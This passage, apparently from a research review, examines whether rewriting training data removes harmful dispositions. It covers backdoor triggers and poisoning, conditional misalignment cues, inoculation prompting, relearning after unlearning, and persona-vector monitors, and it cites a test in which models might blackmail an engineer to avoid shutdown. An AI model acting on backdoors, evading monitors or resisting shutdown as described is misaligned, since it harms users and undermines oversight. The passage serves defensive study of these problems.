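Security researchers have a different reason to rewrite training data, which is to guard against backdoors. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding training examples that pair a trigger phrase with harmful answers. The model then behaves normally until someone uses the phrase. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested whether rewriting every example before fine-tuning removes this danger. They used five backdoor attacks, with triggers such as "BadMagic" and "Current year: 2024", on four models with one to eight billion parameters.

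They also tested poison without a trigger by mixing 2% harmful examples into 5,000 training examples. This made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests in general. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four models.

| Rewriting before fine-tuning | Backdoors | Poison without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Told to make the text secure and relevant | 42.9% | 44.4% |
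| Told to remove malicious intent | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Told to remove malicious intent and shown benign examples | 30.7% | 31.1% |

Plain paraphrasing worked much better against backdoors than against poison without a trigger. A trigger is an exact string of words, much like a surface marker, so any rewording is likely to break it. Without a trigger, the harm is in the content of the requests and responses, which paraphrasing preserves. Against this kind of poison, paraphrasing gave no protection on the two Llama models but lowered the rate by 13 and 17 points on the two Qwen models. The Qwen reductions are more than this explanation predicts, perhaps because the rewriter softened some requests.

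The most successful method gives the rewriter three harmless texts that resemble the one it has to rewrite. Halloran and Bhatt justify it with Bayes' rule. They suppose that the rewriter is in either a benign or a malicious mode, and write b for the harmless texts and x for the text to rewrite:

P(benign | b, x) / P(malicious | b, x) = [P(b | benign) / P(b | malicious)] × [P(benign | x) / P(malicious | x)]

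If the harmless texts are three times as probable in the benign mode, a 50% chance of that mode rises to 75%. The proof assumes that harmless texts are more probable in the benign mode and affect the output only by changing the mode. Whether a real rewriter works this way has to be tested, so the experiments are more persuasive than the theorem.

Showing the rewriter three benign requests as examples, along with the instruction to remove malicious intent, halved the success of triggerless poison compared with the instruction alone, probably because the rewriter borrowed content from those requests. Many of its rewrites therefore likely asked for something else entirely. This protects well against the poison, but it does so by changing what the training examples say.

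### Where deletion works

Epifano's results come from a hard case, a fine-tuning set with thousands of bad answers left in it, so they don't show that deletion is useless in general. Deletion works better when the harm depends on facts that a model can't easily get elsewhere. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of pretraining data. The resulting models lacked that knowledge, and further training on the subject did not easily restore it.

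Toxicity is different, since a model needs no rare facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. It can pick up insults from novels and news reports, and put ordinary words together in hostile ways. Removing the worst pages still leaves plenty to learn from, and can also remove the examples a model needs to recognise toxicity. In the 4chan experiment described earlier, models with some toxic text in their pretraining data were easier to steer away from toxicity afterwards. The poor performance of Maini and colleagues' filtered model fits this pattern, though they measured compliance with harmful requests rather than rude language.

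In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared deleting text with adding it. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models and varied only the training text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the documents. For another, they kept everything and added invented articles, stories and lecture transcripts in which an AI faces a temptation, such as avoiding shutdown, and behaves well. These additions made up about 1% of its training text.

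They then described situations of this kind to each model and asked it to choose between a good and a bad course of action. The unfiltered model chose the bad one 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, and the model with added stories 9%. The stories covered the same situations as these questions, which might have made the test too easy. But on questions about situations the stories didn't cover, the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%, so the improvement didn't come only from memorizing answers.

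With two options, a model that guesses at random chooses the bad one half the time. The unfiltered model chose it 45% of the time, which is close to chance, so that model may have had little tendency either way. In that case, the added stories would have given the model a tendency to choose well rather than removed a tendency to choose badly.

Another result supports the idea that some exposure to bad behaviour can be useful. Tice and colleagues added stories of AIs behaving badly to another model's training data, and that model chose the bad action 51% of the time. Once all the models had received the same chatbot training, it behaved better than the unfiltered model. They suggest that the bad examples may have made the behaviour easier to target in later training, as in the 4chan experiment.

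The benefit of the good stories also lasted through chatbot training. With a prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But when the team fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data, the stories did not protect them from emergent misalignment.

### Harm from harmless examples

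*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn bad conduct from examples that are each acceptable. All the methods so far instead assume that someone can find the harmful texts and delete, reword or correct them. In one of the paper's datasets, the questions are about farming and animal breeding, where choosing animals by sex is normal. After fine-tuning on 1,000 such examples, four small models gave misaligned answers to between 29.2% and 51.1% of questions about equal treatment of men and women, up from between 0.6% and 3.4% before.

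The same happened with privacy. Models trained to recommend keeping and sharing research data also began to recommend keeping and sharing app users' private data. The team had a model write the test questions to match the structure of the training examples, so these rates overstate the danger from ordinary data. But they found a milder version of the effect with Dolly, a widely used training set. One of its questions is which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on 391 such questions made models more likely to say which groups of job applicants an employer should avoid.

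The team explains this effect by similarity between questions. A question about choosing a bull and a question about choosing a manager produce similar activity inside the model, so training that changes its response to one also changes its response to the other. When the team reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most cases. The effect doesn't look like the emergence of a villainous persona, because the trained models hardly changed on the standard questions for emergent misalignment, or on most subjects other than the matching one. The team also found no internal direction for misbehaviour shared across the datasets, although other researchers had found one for harmful advice.

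Shared vocabulary explains only part of the misalignment. When Bakman and colleagues reworded the privacy questions to be as unlike the originals as possible, the misalignment rate fell but stayed well above its level before training. They reworded only the test questions, and nobody has tested whether rewording the training examples would help. A detoxifier would leave those examples unchanged, since advice on breeding cattle contains nothing toxic. Adding 50 examples of good answers about users' privacy brought the rate back to where it started, while adding thousands of general safety examples did not.

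### Which gains come from style

Few of these studies changed style and content separately, and the ones that did got different results because they measured different things. Epifano measured what a model recommends, and found that rewording the bad advice in the training data left the recommendations unchanged or slightly worse. Shao and colleagues measured how toxic a classifier rated a model's text, and found that milder wording made a large difference. Both results make sense if a model learns how to speak mainly from style and how to act mainly from content. The profanity experiment also fits this explanation, since training on harmless facts with swearing mostly produced a model that swears.

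The reduction in backdoor attacks after plain paraphrasing also comes from style, in the narrow sense that it depends on breaking up a particular string of words. The benefit of corrected medical answers comes from content, because their tone stayed much the same. The benefit of the poison defence that shows the rewriter benign examples probably comes from content too.

It is harder to tell whether style or content explains the effect of recontextualization, which changes the tone, adds a moral stance and often supplies new facts in the same rewrite. The rewritten pages produced the largest gain of the three kinds of text that Maini and colleagues added, and Epifano's results make the added content the more likely cause. But he studied fine-tuning on a few thousand answers, and style might matter more over hundreds of billions of tokens, when a model is still learning what kinds of speakers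 exist.

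## How to tell a removed disposition from a hidden one

A model that behaves well after training on rewritten text may lack the harmful disposition, or it may show it only in situations that nobody tested. The dialect experiments found a hidden disposition in models that described African Americans favourably but harshly judged people who wrote in African American English. To tell whether a disposition is gone or hidden, researchers need tests that would expose a hidden one.

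The three views predict different results from such tests. Suppose an editor rewrites abusive posts politely but keeps their claims, and a developer then trains a model on the rewrites.

| Test of the model | If toxicity is a removable style | If toxicity is part of the meaning | If models learn a kind of speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that invite polite harm | Few harmful answers | Harmful answers on the posts' subjects | Harmful answers on unrelated subjects too |
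| Prompts that resemble the training text | No more harm than usual | More harm when the prompt raises those subjects | More harm whenever the prompt suggests that speaker |
| A little training on raw posts | Toxicity returns no faster than in a model that never saw the posts | The posts' claims return faster | Harmful behaviour returns faster on many subjects |
| Measurements of internal activity | No shift towards contempt | A shift on the posts' subjects | A shift even on neutral prompts |

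The last column assumes that harmful claims are stronger evidence about a speaker than a polite tone is. If the tone were stronger evidence, the speaker view would make the same predictions as the removable-style view.

### Harmful answers in polite language

The simplest test is to ask the model questions that it could answer harmfully in polite language, such as whether a grandmother's chest pain can wait until morning. Some questions should be on the subjects of the training text and others on unrelated subjects. The test should also include harmless statements that a sensible model would accept, because otherwise a model could pass by disagreeing with everything.

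The judge of the answers should have played no part in the rewriting, unlike the classifier that Shao and colleagues used. Language models used as judges can also be biased in a less obvious way. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that they favour models trained on data from a related generator, especially when the trained models are small or the questions are subjective. Whether a remark is contemptuous is subjective. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns, for the same reason, against treating agreement between a judge and a related model as independent verification. So if a Llama model did the rewriting, the judge should come from another developer, and people should check a sample of its decisions without knowing which model wrote which answer.

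Even a fair judge can't tell a removed disposition from a hidden one if the training text resembles the test too closely. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe such a case at Anthropic. Their test put Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of that data.

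However, this training did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits of its behaviour. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which Claude advises a user facing a dilemma, produced equally good test results and better audit results. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on cases like the test, because this makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

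The advice dataset also depended on rewriting. In the last step of making it, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. These revisions could change an answer's recommendations and reasons, so they are closer to corrections than to paraphrases. The audits are a reason to include questions that look nothing like the rewritten examples when testing rewritten data.

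### Prompts that restore the original cues

A model can also learn to behave badly only when something in the prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of preventing emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples with the harmful ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts to make the harmful answers look acceptable. All three greatly reduced misalignment on the usual questions. The team then added cues from the training data to those questions.

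| Training | Model | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, of which 20% are poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | The user is bored on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Ordinary chat with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
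| Insecure code that the user wants for teaching | GPT-4.1 | The user is preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The fishing question had the highest rate of the three seafaring questions the team singled out; the other two produced 4.3% and 1.4%. The model's misbehaviour went beyond recommending poisonous fish. With a cue present, these models show the same broad misbehaviour as ordinary misaligned models.

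The second row is the most worrying for developers, who routinely mix data from many sources. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but to 25% with the cue. Training on ordinary chat afterwards worked much better, leaving only 0.41% of answers misaligned. In the original insecure-code experiment, asking for the code openly seemed to prevent the problem. The last row qualifies that result, though it still mostly holds for GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the teaching cue.

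For a model trained on rewritten forum posts, an experimenter should try cues from both the raw posts and the rewrites. Cues from the raw posts, such as usernames, thread titles and an argument already in progress, matter if the model saw raw web text before it saw the rewrites. Cues from the rewrites matter because a model trained on contemptuous posts rewritten as news reports might express contempt mainly when someone asks for a news report.

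A cue can also produce harmful behaviour that has nothing to do with the rewritten posts. Many models will continue an abusive thread abusively whatever they learned from those posts, so the experimenter has to give the same prompt to a model trained without them. If no cue brings out the harmful behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the disposition is gone, since nobody can try every cue. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that a prompt is more likely to bring back suppressed behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one during training. Similar wording only partly predicts a similar internal state, so resemblance to the training text is an unreliable guide to which cues will work.

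### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the harmful answers unchanged but changes the prompts before them. During training, each prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour. Afterwards, users give the model ordinary prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* gives the example of training answers that are all in Spanish and in capital letters. If every training example begins with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers English speakers in English. Anthropic describes the same method for models that learn to cheat on programming tests.

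One explanation is that the prompt accounts for the behaviour, so training puts no pressure on the model to change in general. Another is that the model learns the behaviour in full but makes it depend on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found evidence of such dependence. After ordinary training on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, each in an unusual format, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. Training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this, but adding the prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also revived the persona in many answers.

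Restoring the inoculation prompt caused less misalignment when a model had trained on answers it wrote itself. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, about 12% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned under the restored prompt, compared with 22% when another model had written the training answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate under the restored prompt, from 18.4% to 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

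An experiment from August 2026 tested whether inoculation removes misalignment or hides it. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, with and without the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model trained without the prompt gave misaligned answers to 37.4% of unrelated questions. For the inoculated model, which was trained with it, the rate under ordinary prompts was 3.6%, about the same as before fine-tuning. But when the researcher restored the prompt, the inoculated model gave bad medical advice as faithfully as the other model, and its internal activity moved about halfway back towards that of the misaligned model. The researcher concluded that inoculation had mostly suspended the misalignment instead of removing it.

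The inoculated model's answers to unrelated questions are less clear evidence. With the prompt restored, 36.8% of its answers to a shorter set of questions were misaligned, but so were 39.7% of the original Qwen model's, so the prompt alone could explain the result without any hidden misalignment. A third model, trained with irrelevant facts such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all" as its system prompts, did have a hidden trigger. Restoring the fact raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.4% to 22.6%, while the original model stayed at 0.2%. Several true statements that were not used in its training raised the rate about as much.

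Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed phrase in the training data can become a condition for the model to show what it learned. To reduce this effect, they rephrased the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways. The rephrasing often restored wanted traits that a fixed prompt had suppressed, such as answering in French, but in most of their experiments it also let unwanted traits return. With insecure code, it removed the benefit of inoculation. They still believe that inoculation, when it works well, mostly acts on the unwanted trait.

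*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Inoculation worked better than irrelevant prompts, and some of the protection remained even with the inoculation prompt present. But suppressing a bad behaviour can still fail to produce the desired one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that models inoculated against agreeing with users' false claims rarely gave the correct answer instead.

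Rewriting training data can also introduce fixed patterns. If one program rewrites every abusive post, the posts may all share phrases it uses often, and a model could learn to associate the posts' contempt with those phrases. Using several rewriters with varied instructions would make that less likely.

### How fast the tendency returns

If training has only suppressed a disposition, a little raw data may bring it back quickly. One reason to expect this comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), who examined how preference training makes a model less toxic in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT-2 medium with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred continuation in each pair, here the non-toxic one, more likely relative to the other.

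Lee and colleagues found vectors in GPT-2 that make swear words and insults more likely when active. DPO training lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but it barely changed the parameters, and the vectors remained. The training had shifted the model's internal activity so that it triggered them less. When the team made seven of the vectors ten times as sensitive, the toxicity score rose to 0.458.

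*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested several models and found that explanation incomplete, since the reduced activity of such vectors accounts for only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. Still, the recovery to 0.458 shows that open toxicity was easy to restore. It doesn't show whether polite contempt could also be restored, because the vectors mostly promote openly rude words.

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, measured the return after further training. On prompts that tend to elicit toxicity, GPT-2 medium scored 0.513 originally and 0.224 after DPO. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples raised the score to 0.357, which is 46% of the way back:

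(0.357 − 0.224)/(0.513 − 0.224) = 0.46

The paper's own method trains the model until a classifier can no longer reliably distinguish toxic tokens from harmless ones by their internal representations. With this method, the score rose from 0.206 to 0.294, 29% of the way back. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples hardly changed the score for either method.

When toxicity returns quickly, the tendency may have been hidden, or the model may have learned it afresh. With circuit breakers, another method that Sepahvand and colleagues tested, toxicity rose from 0.332 to 0.678 after ten toxic examples. The original model scored only 0.513, so at least some of that increase must be new. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by giving the same examples to a model trained without the original toxic text and comparing the results. *UNO* (2025) made this comparison for image generators that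 had "forgotten" one category of picture. The generators regained less of the category than a model retrained without it when the pictures were handwritten digits, but more when they were photographs of faces, which suggests that the face generators had kept some of what they were meant to forget.

The result also depends on the amount of raw data. In one of the tests in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a suppressed tendency to deceive stayed at 2% to 3% after ten examples but reached 88.3% after 25. An experimenter who stopped at ten would have concluded that the tendency had been removed. Testing several amounts, such as 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples, produces a curve that can be compared with the one for the model that never saw the toxic text.

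The kind of retraining data also affects how much forgotten content returns. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that retraining on the forgotten examples themselves restores far more than retraining on indirect substitutes such as paraphrases. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a suppressed secret came back within one to three training steps on the secret itself, but not after training on text that never contained it. Harmless data can still sometimes revive forgotten content, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes to syntax. If so, even harmless forum posts might revive what a model learned from abusive posts with similar sentence structure.

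Slow relearning can also wrongly suggest that a disposition was removed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models recovered little forgotten knowledge because their general behaviour had collapsed. A model that can no longer write coherently will be slow to relearn insults, so the experimenter also has to check its ordinary abilities.

### Persona vectors and other internal measures

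A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues used such vectors in 2025 to monitor and predict how fine-tuning changes a model's persona. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Write system prompts that ask for a trait, such as contempt, and others that ask for its opposite.
2. Ask the model the same questions under both kinds of prompt, and record its activity at one layer as a list of numbers, h.
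3. Average the recordings for each kind of prompt, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the persona vector, d = (h⁺ − h⁻)/‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.
4. Add d to the model's activity as it writes, and check that the trait becomes stronger.
5. Fine-tune the model, average its activity on neutral prompts before and after, and calculate how far it has moved along d.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model's activity is just two numbers, which average (5, 6) under the contemptuous prompts and (2, 2) under the respectful ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning moves the model's average on neutral prompts from (2, 3) to (4, 4), the change is (2, 1), and the movement towards contempt is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

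For harmful traits, failing the check in the fourth step doesn't prove that the vector is wrong. *PERSONA* (2026) found that adding the vectors reliably increased most traits, but traits that conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, were hard to increase even when the vectors were added at high strength.

Movement along a persona vector is also hard to interpret, because nearly any fine-tuning changes a model's activity. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) saved copies of four models at intervals during fine-tuning and used internal measures to predict which copies were misaligned. A vector for "evil", built by Chen and colleagues' method, missed 3.7% of the misaligned copies but wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. In Llama and Gemma, harmless training on mathematics moved the models in almost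 the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far.

The August 2026 experiment on inoculation had a similar problem. A model fine-tuned on correct medical advice behaved as well as the original, but it moved 61% of the way to the misaligned model along the direction meant to represent misalignment. Most of that direction apparently reflected training on medical questions. In the invented example, a model fine-tuned on harmless text might also move by (2, 1), in which case none of the movement would be evidence of contempt.

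Measuring several traits together helps. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that combined directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. It missed 1.8% of the misaligned copies and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. However, it needed examples of dangerous training, and it failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, so it is less useful for a model that learned contempt in pretraining.

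Opposite traits may not be opposites inside a model. *PERSONA* found that the vectors for opposed traits point in roughly opposite directions. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how activity shifted in 24 models, each fine-tuned on a different trait. About half of each shift was common to all the models. With that part removed, seemingly opposite traits, such as caring for people and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than random pairs. The findings may differ because persona vectors are computed from opposed prompts, which build in the opposition. A lower contempt score therefore doesn't establish that a model has become respectful.

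### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described so far applies all four tests to models whose training text varies tone and content separately. A suitable experiment could start from several thousand questions and write four answers to each. For the grandmother with chest pain, they might be:

| | Harmful advice | Sound advice |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | Please don't worry. She'll be fine after a good night's rest. | Please call an ambulance now. This may be a heart attack. |
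| Hostile | Stop whining, you fool. She'll be fine after a good night's rest. | Call an ambulance now, you fool. This may be a heart attack. |

Training a separate model on each kind of answer adds the missing combination of hostile tone and harmful advice. The team should compare the results as odds as well as percentages. Suppose a hostile tone triples the odds of misaligned answers whatever the advice. The rate might then rise from 1% to about 3% with sound advice, and from 20% to about 43% with harmful advice. The second increase is far larger in percentage points, even though the odds triple in both cases.

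These four models would show how tone and content interact. To evaluate rewriting, the team also needs several versions of one large training set that differ only in how the team handles the harmful passages.

| Version | What the training set contains in their place |
|---|---|
| Raw | The harmful passages, unchanged |
| Deleted | The same amount of ordinary text |
| Rewritten in style only | Polite paraphrases that keep every claim |
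| Changed in content | Polite text that corrects the claims or warns about them |
| Rewritten neutral text | The ordinary text from the deleted version, after the same program has rewritten it |

The last version has the same purpose as the neutral teacher in the dolphin experiment. If rewriting harmless text about gardening improves a model's behavior, the improvement comes from the rewriter's wording or habits, not from removing toxicity.

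Before training, people should write down what each version of a passage implies to check that the paraphrases keep its claims, as in the test proposed earlier for rewritten hate speech. Some passages will fail, such as pure insults that make no claim. The team should remove these from every version of the training data and report how many there were.

At least three rewriters from different developers should each produce the three rewritten versions. Three rewriters would produce nine training sets, or 11 with the raw and deleted ones. Three training runs on each set would produce 33 models. Ideally, the team would pretrain these models from scratch, because a model already trained on raw web text may have acquired the disposition from it. Other teams have pretrained models of one to seven billion parameters for comparable experiments. Models of that size may be too small to show consistent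 emergent misalignment, so the team should also fine-tune a much larger model on the same 11 sets.

The internal test works best on the fine-tuned models because they began as copies of one model, with the same internal coordinates. A persona vector from the original can therefore measure them all. Two models pretrained from different random parameters don't share coordinates, so each would need its own vector.

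### The share removed

For each test, the team can measure how much of the effect of deletion a rewrite achieves:

share removed = (raw − rewritten)/(raw − deleted)

Each term is the result for the model trained on that version. A share of 0 means rewriting achieved nothing, and a share of 1 means it worked as well as deletion. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Measure | Raw | Rewritten | Deleted | Share removed |
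|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly toxic answers | 40% | 12% | 10% | 28/30 = 0.93 |
| Polite endorsement of harm | 30% | 26% | 10% | 4/20 = 0.20 |

Judged by toxicity alone, this rewrite would look almost as good as deletion, but it left most of the polite harm in place. Averaging the two shares would give 0.57, which describes neither result. A share of 1 doesn't mean a model is harmless, since even the model trained on the deleted version is toxic 10% of the time here.

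The other tests fit the same formula. For the cue test, the three terms are rates of harm under the same cue. For the return test, they are rates of harm after the same amount of raw text. For persona vectors, they are positions along the vector, and the subtraction cancels any shift that all the models share.

The formula is undefined when deletion has no effect, because the denominator is zero, and unstable when deletion has little effect. For example, when Epifano treated 10% of the bad medical answers, the misalignment rate was 28.5% for the raw data, 29.6% after paraphrasing and 28.4% after deletion. The share removed is −1.1/0.1, or −11, which is meaningless.

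The share's sign is also misleading when deletion makes a model worse. In the pretraining experiment by Maini and colleagues, the attack success rate was 38.8% with raw text, 43.8% with filtered text and 33.6% once rewritten pages were added. The formula gives 5.2/(−5.0), or about −1, even though rewriting helped. The share can also exceed 1 when correcting a bad answer works better than deleting it. Reports should therefore always give the three underlying rates beside the share.

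The uncertainty is easy to estimate. If each of the three rates has an independent standard error of σ, the standard error of a share S is approximately

σ/|raw − deleted| × √(1 + S² + (1 − S)²)

With σ at two percentage points, the standard error is 0.09 for the invented share of 0.93 and 0.13 for the share of 0.20, so the difference between the two shares is unlikely to be chance. If deletion lowered the rate by only two points, the standard error for a share of 0.5 would be 1.2, which is too large for the result to be useful. A sensible rule is to report a share only when the gap between the raw and deleted rates is several times its own standard error.

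### Results that would favour each view

If the style-only rewrites removed nearly all the harm on every test, including polite endorsement, that would be strong evidence that toxicity is a removable style. It would also mean that paraphrasing is enough to clean training data.

The invented shares of 0.93 and 0.20 would count against that view, but they fit both of the others. If the remaining harm appeared only on the subjects of the training passages, the model would most likely have learned the passages' claims. That would favour the view that toxicity is part of the meaning, especially if changing the content removed the harm. If training on polite prejudice also led to bad medical advice or deceit, the model would seem to have learned a kind of speaker. Training on hostile but sound advice would be another test, because only the speaker view gives a reason to expect it to affect a model's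 honesty.

The results from the rewritten neutral text could change the interpretation of all the others. Suppose the model trained on it endorses harm 6% of the time, against 10% for the model trained on the same text before rewriting. Rewriting alone has then improved the model's behaviour, so the style-only version should be compared with 6% instead of 10%, and the share for polite endorsement falls from 4/20 to 4/24, or 0.17. If the share differed greatly between rewriters whose paraphrases keep the same claims, the differences would probably come from the rewriters' own wording or traits.

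The team should also calculate the share separately for profanity, insults, slurs and harmful claims, because the answer may differ between these kinds of toxic text.
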